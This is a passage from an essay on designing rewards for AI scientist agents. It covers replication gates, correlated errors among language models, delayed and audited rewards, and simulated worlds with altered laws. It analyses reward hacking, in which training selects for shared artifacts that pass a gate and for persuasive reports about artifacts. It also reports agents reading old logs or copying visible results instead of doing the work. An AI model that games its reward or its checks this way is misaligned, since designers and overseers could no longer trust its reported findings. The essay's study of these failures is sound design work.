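With three replications, cutting s from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the share of true claims from 1% to 20%. Going from three replications to ten while s stays at 0.05 lowers the share, because each extra test rejects a fifth of the remaining true effects and none of the shared artifacts. A long run of successes can therefore be slight evidence against a claim.

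How independent a gate's replications must be therefore depends on the base rate. In the earlier example, where 8 of 108 claims were true, three replications would make at least half of the passing claims true as long as s was below about 4%. If only one claim in a thousand is true and f = 0.1, three replications can't achieve this whatever the value of s, and four can only if s is below about one in 3,000.

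We can't measure s by counting failed replications, because an artifact that both laboratories share will replicate successfully. Engineers often estimate β from a checklist of how much the components have in common in design and operation. A designer could draw up a similar checklist for two laboratories, but it would be hard to turn it into an estimate of s without data on past artifacts.

### When a second instrument helps

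Philosophers of science have studied the same question under the name of robustness. Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) discusses the long tradition of using several methods to triangulate on one phenomenon. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* summarises Wimsatt's argument for doing this, which is that if n methods each mislead independently with probability p, they all mislead with probability p^n.

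This is the formula above with s set to zero. Three methods that each mislead 10% of the time would all mislead together once in a thousand cases. Wimsatt asked only for "at least partial independence", which can be much weaker than it sounds. If the methods share just 5% of their artifacts, the chance that an artifact passes all three is 51 times as high.

The argument also assumes that different methods rarely produce the same artifact for different reasons. The philosopher Robert Hudson, a critic of robustness, describes its core claim as the view that such a coincidence is "highly unlikely" (quoted in *Seeing Things*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). The 17 keV neutrino is a difficult case for that claim, because different faults at Oxford and Berkeley distorted the data in the same place.

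There are even situations in which a second instrument is worse than a second reading from the first. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model an instrument that is reliable with probability r and then always gives the right answer. If it is unreliable, it answers at random and gives a positive result with probability a. Positive results from two instruments confirm a claim more strongly than two from the same instrument only if

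1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

If r = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the left side is −0.44. Two positive results from one instrument then multiply the odds that the effect exists by 26, while one positive result from each of two instruments multiplies them by only about 12. An instrument that gives random results would produce two positives only 1% of the time, so getting two is good evidence that the instrument works.

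A drifting microscope, however, gives much the same wrong reading every time. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) replaces the random instruments with systematically biased ones and finds that varied evidence regains its advantage. Suppose one in ten unreliable instruments always gives a positive result and the others never do. A second reading from the same instrument then adds nothing, so the odds rise by a factor of only 3.5, while a second instrument still brings the factor to about 12.

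Claveau adds that when independence comes in degrees, more of it does not always mean stronger confirmation. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that an unreliable instrument in either model provides no relevant information. Real instruments usually provide some. For example, a microscope that reads 20% too high can still rank materials correctly by friction. But systematic errors are the greater danger for a gate, so a second instrument is usually the better choice.

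Bovens and Hartmann's model also implies that a laboratory's second confirmation of a theory can lower confidence in the theory, even when it tests a different prediction. This can happen when the laboratory is probably unreliable and, if unreliable, would confirm 90% of whatever it tested. The second confirmation makes it look more like a laboratory that confirms almost everything. A replication should therefore count for little if the replicator has never rejected a claim.

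### Choosing a test that could rule something out

Schupbach thinks that philosophers have been wrong to look for independence. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected that their unusual shape was the cause, but pollen from other plants jiggled too. He then wondered whether the cause was some vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and these also moved.

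The experiments were far from independent, because most of the set-up stayed the same. Each was still valuable because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Einstein's 1905 work supplied the explanation that remained, the constant motion of the liquid's own molecules.

Under Schupbach's rule, a new test counts if the favoured explanation strongly predicts a positive result and a surviving rival strongly predicts a negative one. A positive result then makes the favoured explanation more probable. *Robustness Reexamined* restates the formal conditions that guarantee this.

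Mesosomes, bag-shaped structures that biologists saw in early electron micrographs of bacteria, failed a test of this kind. They appeared or disappeared depending on how biologists prepared the sample, which showed that they were artifacts. Repeating the usual preparation on more bacteria would not have revealed the error, because it would have produced mesosomes again.

This gives a designer a practical procedure:

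1. List every cause that could have produced the anomaly.
2. For each available replication, predict the result under each cause.
3. Choose replications so that every ordinary cause would make at least one of them fail.

Suppose the friction agent reports an excess of 20%. The table shows whether the excess would remain in each replication.

| Replication | Friction law fails | Microscope has drifted | Bad batch of tips | Bug in analysis code | Film on the sample |
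|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another calibrated microscope, everything else the same | stays | vanishes | stays | stays | stays |
| Tips from another maker | stays | stays | vanishes | stays | stays |
| Newly written analysis code | stays | stays | stays | vanishes | stays |
| Samples cleaned in another way | stays | stays | stays | stays | vanishes |

Suppose drift causes 40% of such artifacts, tips 30%, code 20% and films 10%, and that an artifact has a 10% chance of passing a test for its cause. Repeating the first replication three times would still let through 60% of all artifacts, because it tests only for drift. Running each of the four replications once would let through 10%.

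A single replication that changes all four things at once also passes 10%, and it keeps 80% of true effects, whereas four separate tests keep only 41%. Changing everything at once is therefore better for a replication gate. But if the excess vanishes, nobody knows which change removed it, so changing one thing at a time, as Brown did, is better for finding the cause.

Changing everything also offers some protection against causes nobody listed. OPERA's team examined a long list of delays and still missed a loose fibre. Schupbach says tests can be very similar overall as long as they rule out the salient rival explanations. That is reasonable when the list of rivals is good, but an agent exploring unfamiliar materials will often have a poor list.

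Some parts of a replication are difficult to vary. For example, every replicator compares its reading with the same textbook prediction, so repeating the measurement, however carefully, would not reveal a mistake in calculating that prediction. To catch such a mistake, someone has to recalculate the prediction separately.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

AI agents that replicate one another's work may share a base model, training data, software libraries and expectations about the answer. Two agents asked to fit a friction curve might write nearly the same code with the same default settings. An agent that reads logs from earlier runs could also copy their errors.

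*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

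Choosing models from different companies helped little. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other features, having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. One pair with no publicly stated connection chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

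Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion using a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree if their errors were independent. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, their chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

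Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and early results suggested that a different architecture might not reverse it.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, two models that give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most, because they make fewer real mistakes, so it could account for part of the trend.

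Work from 2026 converts the correlations into an effective number of independent answers. If n answers have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However many answers are added, this can't exceed 1/ρ, just as s sets a limit in the replication formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge text, while *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates.

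| Work | Answers combined | Average error correlation | Worth in independent answers | Limit with unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 | 1.7 |

In the first of these, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such item. A typical judge seems to have been wrong on roughly a third of the items, so the whole panel shared about 15% of its errors, three times the value of s used in the first example.

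The judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. The numerical estimates are perhaps the closest to a friction measurement, and the models tended to err in the same direction on the same quantities.

A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

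These percentages come from models answering questions or judging text, so they do not estimate s for laboratory work, where an agent with its own microscope obtains new data. Two agents built on the same model could be good checks on each other's tips and calibration but would be poor at checking each other's choice of statistical method.

Replicators that all trust the textbook might also make the opposite error and dismiss the same true anomaly. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks a correct answer wrong whenever it would have answered differently. Zhang and Li's agents often kept to established biology when the data contradicted it, which suggests that replicators could do the same. The 0.8 chance of detecting a true effect would then be too optimistic, and adding replicators would not make up for it.

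A designer can reduce both problems by leaving less to the model's judgement. The designer can have people write the analysis code, and can withhold the original agent's claimed value from the replicating agent.

### Training against a fixed gate

The formula treats s as a constant, but training can increase it. Under the earlier scheme, the reward is 100 for an anomaly that replicates and −20 for one that doesn't, with 1 subtracted in either case. With one replication, s = 0.05 and f = 0.1, the average reward for an artifact is −3.6, so the gate appears to discourage artifacts. But the reward is 99 for a shared artifact and averages −9 for any other, so an agent can still do very well by producing shared artifacts.

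In one simple form of training, the designer trains the model to imitate only the runs that passed the gate. Shared artifacts pass every time and other artifacts pass one time in ten, so each round multiplies the ratio of shared to other artifacts by ten.

| Rounds of training | Artifacts that are shared errors | Artifacts that pass one replication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 34% | 41% |
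| 2 | 84% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% |

Requiring three replications of the same kind would speed this up. Only one in a thousand unshared artifacts would pass, so shared errors would make up 98% of the artifacts left after a single round. Shared errors would also become more common relative to true discoveries, because only about half of true discoveries pass three replications.

Suppose the replicators buy the same tips as the agent, and these tips exaggerate friction on soft materials. Runs on soft materials then earn more rewards, and training makes the agent choose soft materials more often. The designer sees the replication rate rise and may well mistake this for progress.

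Training can select for artifacts only if the agent's choices affect which artifacts it produces. If a bug raised every reading by the same percentage whatever the agent did, there would be no differences to select between. But most faults probably have larger effects in some conditions than in others, and an agent that chooses its own experiments can come to choose those conditions more often.

The formula predicts this, but researchers do not seem to have tested it by training an agent against a fixed replication gate. The nearest evidence comes from models that grade other models without an answer key. Kim and colleagues found that these judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would also give.

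Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models on 8,707 questions. The correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). If these scores were a training reward, a model could raise its reward by making the judge's mistakes. But Goel and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show how quickly a model would learn to do this in training.

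Requiring every claim to pass two replication methods makes shared errors harder to exploit than testing each claim with one method picked at random. Suppose the designer's methods have different weaknesses, and an artifact always passes one of them but has only a 10% chance of passing each of the others. If the designer picks one method at random for each claim, it takes more than 12 methods to bring the artifact's chance of passing below 17.5%, the point at which it stops being worthwhile. Requiring every claim to pass two methods brings that chance down to 10% or less, even if the designer has only two.

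The designer should also keep one method out of training and use it to check a random sample of the claims that passed. If a growing share fail this check, the agent is probably learning to exploit the gate's errors. The results must never affect the reward, or training would start to favour artifacts that pass this check as well.

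## What does waiting for replication cost a learning system?

A scientist who waits two years for money in escrow still knows which experiment earned it, but a training procedure can use a late reward only if the designer has stored the whole run that earned it. By the time the reward arrives, training may also have changed the agent's policy.

If a learning system is rewarded only after replication, few runs earn a reward, and the rewards arrive late and are noisy. Running more tests produces more rewards but doesn't make them arrive sooner. Replicating only a sample of claims saves laboratory time but makes the rewards noisier.

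### Few rewards

In the running example, the original agent makes 108 claims in 10,000 tests, and about 12 of those claims pass one replication. The agent earns no reward for the other 9,988 or so tests.

Many language-model agents learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. The agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. With eight attempts per group and a 0.12% chance that each gets a reward, that would happen in about 99% of groups.

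A penalty for failed claims helps a little, because the 96 failures would score differently from the runs that reported nothing. The agent could then learn something from about 8% of groups, but from most of those it would learn to make fewer claims.

### Twenty-eight years for one verdict

The false anomalies described earlier took between a few weeks and 14 years to resolve, but it can take much longer. The DAMA experiments in Italy first reported a possible sign of dark matter in 1997, and strong tests using the same detector material have only recently produced results.

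Dark matter is unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. If our galaxy sits in a cloud of dark-matter particles, the Earth should move through the cloud fastest around 2 June and slowest in December. The number of collisions in a detector should then rise and fall over the year:

change in rate = S cos[2π(t − t₀) / 1 year]

Here S is the size of the yearly change and t₀ is 2 June. DAMA looked for this pattern in sodium iodide crystals, which give off light when a particle hits them. *Model-independent results from DAMA/LIBRA-phase2-empowered* (Bernabei, Belli and colleagues, 2026) combines data from all the DAMA sodium iodide experiments and reports a significance of 15.3 sigma for the pattern. A reward based on surprisal would be 120 nats for this result, six times the reward for OPERA's first paper.

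Other kinds of detector have found nothing. *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, 2026) reports that the xenon experiments are more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA. But comparing xenon with sodium iodide requires assumptions about how dark matter interacts with each. Heikinheimo, Sassi and colleagues tried a wide range of such assumptions in *DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal* (2026) and could not reconcile DAMA with the other detectors. A test that uses sodium iodide, as DAMA does, avoids most of these assumptions.

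Such a test was hard to build because few laboratories could make crystals as pure as DAMA's. ANAIS-112, in Spain, received its first crystals in 2012 and took data from August 2017 to January 2026. COSINE-100, in South Korea, ran from October 2016 to March 2023. ANAIS records about 3,200 background counts per day per tonne of crystal in each keV of energy, from radioactivity and other sources. The yearly change that DAMA reports is only about 10 in the same units. ANAIS therefore had to detect a change of about 0.3% that repeats once a year.

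*Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112* (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2025) combines data from the two experiments. The table gives the size of the yearly change, in counts per day per tonne per keV.

| Data | Energies of 1–6 keV | Energies of 2–6 keV |
|---|---|---|
| DAMA, values used for the comparison | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| ANAIS-112, six years | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 |
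| Both tests combined, three years | −0.2 ± 2.6 | 2.1 ± 2.8 |
| Both tests combined, about six years | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 |

The three-year data disagreed with DAMA by 3.7 sigma in the wider energy range and 2.6 in the narrower one. With about six years of data, the disagreement grew to 4.7 and 3.5 sigma. More computing power could not have sped up the replication much, because the experiments had to wait for more collisions.

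Bernabei and colleagues have not accepted the verdict. They point to differences in detector performance, shielding, electronics and analysis. The most serious objection concerns the quenching factor, which is how much light a crystal gives off when a particle hits an atomic nucleus, compared with an electron recoil of the same energy. DAMA's published factor for sodium is 0.30, but ANAIS measured 0.21 in its own crystals. If the crystals differ that much, DAMA's range of 2–6 keV corresponds to 1.3–4.0 keV at ANAIS. Martinez and colleagues report that ANAIS still disagrees with DAMA by 4.2 sigma after this correction. Busoni, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *DAMA/LIBRA and dark matter*, put the overall disagreement above 5 sigma in the most physically plausible cases. They found that reducing it to a reasonable level took a lot of tuning.

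The two tests are not fully independent, because the same company grew the crystals for both from similar powder. ANAIS has one useful extra control, a similar module without a crystal, which records events that don't come from the sodium iodide (*Towards a Robust Model-Independent Test of the DAMA/LIBRA Dark Matter Signal*, 2025).

Nobody has established what causes DAMA's yearly pattern. One suggestion is that the pattern comes from subtracting the average rate of each year or so of data. If the background rose slowly, this would leave a sawtooth that resembles a yearly cycle. However, Bernabei and colleagues reanalysed their last three years of data with a single background level and found much the same pattern. They dismantled the detector in autumn 2024, so nobody can now test it for a fault.

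An agent that made DAMA's claim in 1997 would have waited until 2025 for the combined result. Even then, it would be unclear which of the agent's actions, if any, deserved a penalty.

### Delay measured in steps

Reinforcement learning usually measures delay in steps, the number of actions between a choice and its reward. Many algorithms multiply a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for

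0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7% of its value. A replication reward of 100 then counts for only 0.66 at the start of the run. An agent that saves one unit of cost by skipping an early calibration would come out ahead even if doing so lost it the whole reward.

The designer can avoid this by setting γ to 1, but must then solve the credit-assignment problem of working out which of the 500 actions earned the reward. If all 500 actions contribute equally and independently to the variation in reward between runs, the correlation between any one action and the reward is 1/√500, or about 0.045. It takes about 2,000 runs for that correlation to reach two standard errors. With 12 rewards in every 10,000 tests, the agent would learn very slowly.

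RUDDER, an influential approach by Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), trains a model to predict the final reward from the run so far, then credits each action with the change in the prediction. Suppose a successful replication is worth 100 points. If the predicted chance of replication falls from 50% to 20% when the microscope agent skips a calibration, that action gets −30 points. RUDDER was much faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards.

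Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, use a language model for a similar purpose. This judge reads the finished run, scores it, and gives each of the agent's turns a weight, which determines how much credit the turn gets in training. They note that another 2026 team reported negative results with similar weights, so the method may depend on details.

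Both approaches divide up a reward or a prediction of one. They don't make the laboratory's verdict arrive any sooner.

### Delay measured in months

The length of the delay in calendar time also matters, because the agent keeps working while it waits. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) analysed the effect of delay in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs. They measured regret, the total payoff lost by not always choosing the best option.

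If each option's average reward stays fixed, delay adds to the regret roughly in proportion to the number of outstanding results. If rewards can change arbitrarily, delay multiplies the regret, by about the square root of the delay for the usual bounds. A delay of 100 choices then makes the bound about ten times larger.

The fixed case is probably the better comparison for physics, since the laws of friction don't change while a laboratory tests them. This is fairly encouraging, because in that case the loss from delay stops growing once results start to arrive. But the delay is the number of choices the agent makes while it waits, so a faster agent has a longer delay. An agent that makes 20 claims a day and waits six months for each verdict has about 3,650 results outstanding.

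A language-model agent also has far more than a few fixed options, and its policy may have changed by the time a reward arrives. The reward shows how well the old policy's actions worked. To use it correctly, the designer can multiply the update by an importance weight:

weight = π_new(run) / π_old(run)

The weight is the probability of the whole run under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Each probability is a product over all the actions, so small changes compound. Over 500 actions, the weight is 145 if the new policy makes each action 1% more likely and 0.007 if it makes each 1% less likely.

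A few runs with enormous weights can then dominate the average. If the probability of each action has typically changed by a fraction σ, independently of the others, then n old runs of 500 actions are worth roughly

n × e^(−500σ²)

new ones. When σ is 5%, 1,000 old runs are worth about 290 new ones. When σ is 10%, they are worth about seven. Designers often limit the weights, which reduces the noise but means that the update no longer matches the current policy. Skipping the correction makes this mismatch worse.

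Alternatively, the designer can freeze the policy until the results arrive. In the earlier example, an agent rewarded for every claim almost stopped calibrating after 14 updates. If a replication gate reversed the incentive and each replication took six months, 14 updates in the right direction would take seven years, which is longer than anyone would keep training the same model.

Replication results that are months old are still informative, because whether a claim replicated doesn't change when the agent's policy does. They may therefore be more useful for training a forecaster, which predicts replication from the details of a claim, than for updating the agent directly.

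### Replicating a random sample

A designer who can't afford to replicate every claim can choose a random fraction p and pay R/p, instead of R, when one of them passes. A claim that would pass then earns

p × (R / p) = R

on average, the same as before. The variance of the reward is

p × (R / p)² − R² = R²(1 − p) / p

If the designer replicates 5% of claims, the variance is 19R², so the standard deviation is about 4.4R. With R = 100, one passing claim in 20 receives a reward of 2,000 and the rest receive nothing. The designer would need about 1,900 passing claims to estimate their average reward to within 10%, and would send 95 of them to a laboratory.

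The penalty has to grow in the same way. In the earlier example, an artifact with a 10% chance of passing lost the agent 9 on average. With 5% audits, a reward of 2,000 and a penalty of 400 give the same average loss. If the designer raises only the reward, the agent gains about 8 on average instead. Some training procedures cap large rewards, which also breaks the scheme. A cap of 500 would cut the average reward for a passing claim from 100 to 25.

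For training alone, ignoring untested claims is better than giving them a reward of zero, which treats a good claim like a bad one just because it wasn't randomly selected for an audit. If the designer updates the policy only on audited claims and gives them the ordinary reward R, the average update points in the same direction as it would with the zeros included, but with less noise.

This also shows that auditing saves little. With this method, auditing 5% of 2,000 claims teaches the agent as much as replicating all of 100 claims, but leaves 1,900 claims unchecked. Audits make more sense when people want the unchecked claims for other reasons, or when the agent plans ahead and behaves better because any claim might be tested.

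### Paying on a forecast

A forecast of whether a claim will replicate can arrive within days. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay out if a replication succeeds, so the price acts as a forecast. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences, and found that the markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly.

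That is useful but too weak to replace a gate. Roughly half of those findings replicated, whereas only 8 of the original agent's 108 claims are true. If forecasters were right about 73% of the true claims and 73% of the false ones, they would approve about 6 of the 8 true claims and 27 of the 100 false ones, so only 18% of the approved claims would be true.

Forecasters also rely on what they already believe. Most physicists would have bet against OPERA's result and been right, but they would probably have bet against a real violation too. Rewarding claims that experts expect to replicate therefore works against the purpose of an anomaly reward. And because forecasters judge the written report, training on their forecasts would reward persuasive reports.

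A designer can combine forecasts with random audits to avoid some of this. Let F be the forecast probability that the claim will pass, and let the outcome be 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The agent receives

immediately: R × F

after an audit: R × (outcome − F) / p

On average, these add up to R for a claim that passes and zero for one that fails, however inaccurate the forecast. An agent that fools the forecaster gains R × F immediately but loses the same amount, on average, through audits.

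Good forecasts also reduce noise. For a passing claim with a forecast of 90%, the variance falls from 19R² to 0.19R². For an artifact with the same forecast, the variance is about 15R², because a large reward is taken back only in the rare case of an audit.

However, the agent gets the forecast reward immediately and the correction only after replication. If the designer updates the policy every week and replication takes six months, the designer will have made 26 updates based on forecasts alone before the first correction. That could be enough for the agent to learn to write persuasive reports about artifacts, and the correction would then apply to an old policy.

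### AI agents that replicate papers

AI agents can replicate some work within hours. Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, propose a public system that would check computational results when a paper is submitted and give them a green, amber or red badge. They want a $10 million pilot to cover 15,000 papers in three years, or about $670 per paper. By comparison, they say, the Many Labs project replicated fewer than 30 psychology studies over several years.

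Falck and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday to replicate research. They built 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and must produce its own version of the figure. It has 60 minutes and a share of one graphics processor. If the full experiment is too large, it must run a faithful smaller one.

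Faraday has 27 billion parameters and directs a much larger coding agent, Codex running GPT-5.5. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from a field held out of training. These percentages measure how often Faraday beat the other agents, not how often it replicated a paper. An AI judge gave the scores, but human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge had found it better.

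The scoring would need to change before such an agent could be used in a replication gate. The judge is given the original figure and scores the replication on five criteria. Two are how closely the new figure matches the original and how well the replication supports the paper's claim. The other three are whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing time, and scientific integrity. If the paper is wrong, an agent that correctly finds no effect could lose marks on the first two, so training on this score might produce agents that tend to confirm papers' claims.

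Hans and Bilionis (2026) report in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* that, in 12 runs on four papers, their agent matched all 158 results it set out to reproduce. But the agent chose how to divide each paper into targets and what counted as a match, and these choices varied between runs. A replication gate would need both to be set in advance.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues used a stricter test in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. Their agents received the original data and a description of the methods for 48 social-science papers, but not the code, the results or the paper. When early versions let the models see the results, the models often copied them. With the results hidden, the three best agents got the sign of a coefficient right more than 85% of the time, and their estimates fell within the original 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time.

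People had already verified that all 48 papers were reproducible, so the misses were mostly false alarms. Kohler and colleagues attribute them mainly to incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers. A gate that required agreement within the confidence interval might reject up to three in ten sound results, unless agents also had to document their methods much better than people do.

Kohler and colleagues distinguish reproducing a result, which uses the same data, from replicating it, which uses new data. For many machine-learning claims, an agent can do both on a computer, because running the experiment again produces new data. For a claim about friction, rerunning or rewriting the code checks only the analysis. Hans and Bilionis state that their system does not cover the physical process that produced the data.

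OPERA's result would have been wrong even with perfect code. In the earlier friction example, where bugs caused 20% of the artifacts, a check that catches 90% of bugs would let through 82% of all artifacts. Training against that check would favour equipment faults, since those would still earn the reward.

Such checks are still worth running before a laboratory starts work, because they take few resources and each bug they catch avoids a physical replication. The designer should let results that pass proceed to the laboratory but not reward the pass itself.

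### A preference for quick claims

Requiring replication before reward affects what an agent chooses to study, even when the replication is done honestly. Suppose the friction agent can look for anomalies in fresh surfaces, which another laboratory can test in a week, or in surfaces worn by a year of sliding, which take more than a year to test. Both kinds of claim are equally likely to be true. If training lasts one year, nearly all the claims about fresh surfaces are tested in time, and none of the claims about worn surfaces are. If the designer gives untested claims a reward of zero, the agent learns that studying wear earns nothing.

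The essay *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* predicts something similar when a cheap screening test comes before slow validation, because agents will get very good at finding candidates that pass the screen. A laboratory might properly test five candidates while an agent proposes 500. The essay uses the term "validation debt" for the gap between how promising a line of research looks and how much real checking it has had.

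Some preference for claims that can be checked quickly is sensible, because researchers soon find the errors in work as easy to repeat as LK-99. The designer also gets more verdicts for the same money from claims that anyone can check in a week. But a designer who wants discoveries about ageing batteries, long-term drug effects or the climate can't rely on such claims alone.

The audit formula can correct part of the bias. If 20% of wear claims get a verdict before training ends, and chance alone decides which ones, the designer can give a reward of 5R for each of those that passes. The average reward then matches that for quick claims, and the reward has a variance of 4R².

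Successful and failed replications can take different lengths of time, so the results available when a reward is assigned may not be a random sample. DAMA's own evidence for its claim reached 6.3 sigma by 2003, but strong contrary evidence from detectors using the same material took about two decades longer. A gate that passed any claim with no failed replication would have rewarded DAMA's claim in the meantime. The designer should leave such claims unresolved and give no reward for them yet.

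If no claim about wear can get a verdict before training ends, no weighting will help. The designer must then either keep using verdicts on claims made by a model that has since been replaced, or train the agent on claims that can be checked faster, such as those about simulated worlds whose laws are already known.

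## Can agents be trained on anomalies whose truth is already known?

The designer of a simulated world knows which laws it obeys, so a program can check an agent's claim about them within minutes, with no laboratory experiment. Suppose the friction agent works with a simulated microscope. In some runs, the designer changes the friction law. In others, the law stays the same but the microscope drifts or has a worn tip, and in the rest everything is normal. A changed law and a drifting microscope can both make measured friction 20% higher than expected, and the agent earns its reward by telling them apart.

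Researchers have built many worlds with altered laws, though mainly to test agents rather than train them. Planted instrument faults seem to be much rarer.

### Worlds with altered laws

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 small worlds whose physics differs from ours. Some contain invisible particles that pull on the visible ones, and in one the force periodically reverses. The agent chooses the starting positions, speeds and charges of test particles. A simulator then calculates the force between every pair of particles and returns their paths, with about 5% random noise.

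At the end, the agent submits a written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. The agent passes if the program's squared error on new particles is below 10% of the variance in their positions and an AI judge, using a human-written marking guide, scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
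|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% |

Four of the 11 models passed no worlds, and even the best models consistently failed in those where they had to infer something hidden, such as an extra dimension. Newer models would probably do better.

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Claude Opus 4.7 explained more worlds correctly, a difference that scoring predictions alone would not have shown. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to choose a law early and then adjust its numbers instead of rethinking it.

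The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, ran a broader test in June 2026. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a group of agents that propose hypotheses, choose experiments and run them with simulated instruments. Albert had up to 24 hours in each of five worlds, which had about five hidden rules apiece.

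| World | Rules found with GPT-5.5 | Rules found with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | all but one | all |
| Chemistry | all 5 | 2 |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | at most 3 in each | at most 3 in each |

If every world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16.

Those figures overstate how well a model does in a typical run, because ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. An agent with a 40% chance of finding each of five rules would average two rules per run, but 2.9 in the best of three runs.

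ARIA also didn't penalise wrong rules. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge that a model that finds three rules and invents two may score the same as one that finds three and invents none. This makes the score easy to interpret, but using it as a training reward would teach an agent to list every rule it could think of. They would like to add penalties for false claims.

In early runs, Albert's agents could see old logs and shared folders, and some tried to read previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. One run could benefit from another's discoveries, so the runs were no longer independent. Rowstron and Chadha don't consider this cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but they now isolate each run. In training, such a leak would reward agents for looking up the answers.

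Another ARIA test shows an advantage of knowing the truth. An agent mixes 40 ingredients to make a better alloy and gets noisy measurements of each mixture, but its final score depends on the alloy's true quality. A lucky reading therefore doesn't raise the score. A real laboratory can't score agents this way because it has only the measurements.

### Worlds where nothing is wrong

Albert's agents and those in DiscoverPhysics work in worlds designed to break familiar laws, so they never learn what happens when they claim a violation in an ordinary world. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an ordinary world as a control. Its system, LongChang, puts an agent in a simulated room with balls and boxes. Fourteen scenes each change one law, and a fifteenth follows normal physics. The agent gets a prompt to explore freely,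 with no mention of altered laws.

An AI judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on the normal scene because they claimed a false anomaly or gave an unsupported explanation. For example, DeepSeek-Flash reported that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it. The tile was only decoration, and the ball was already moving before each push.

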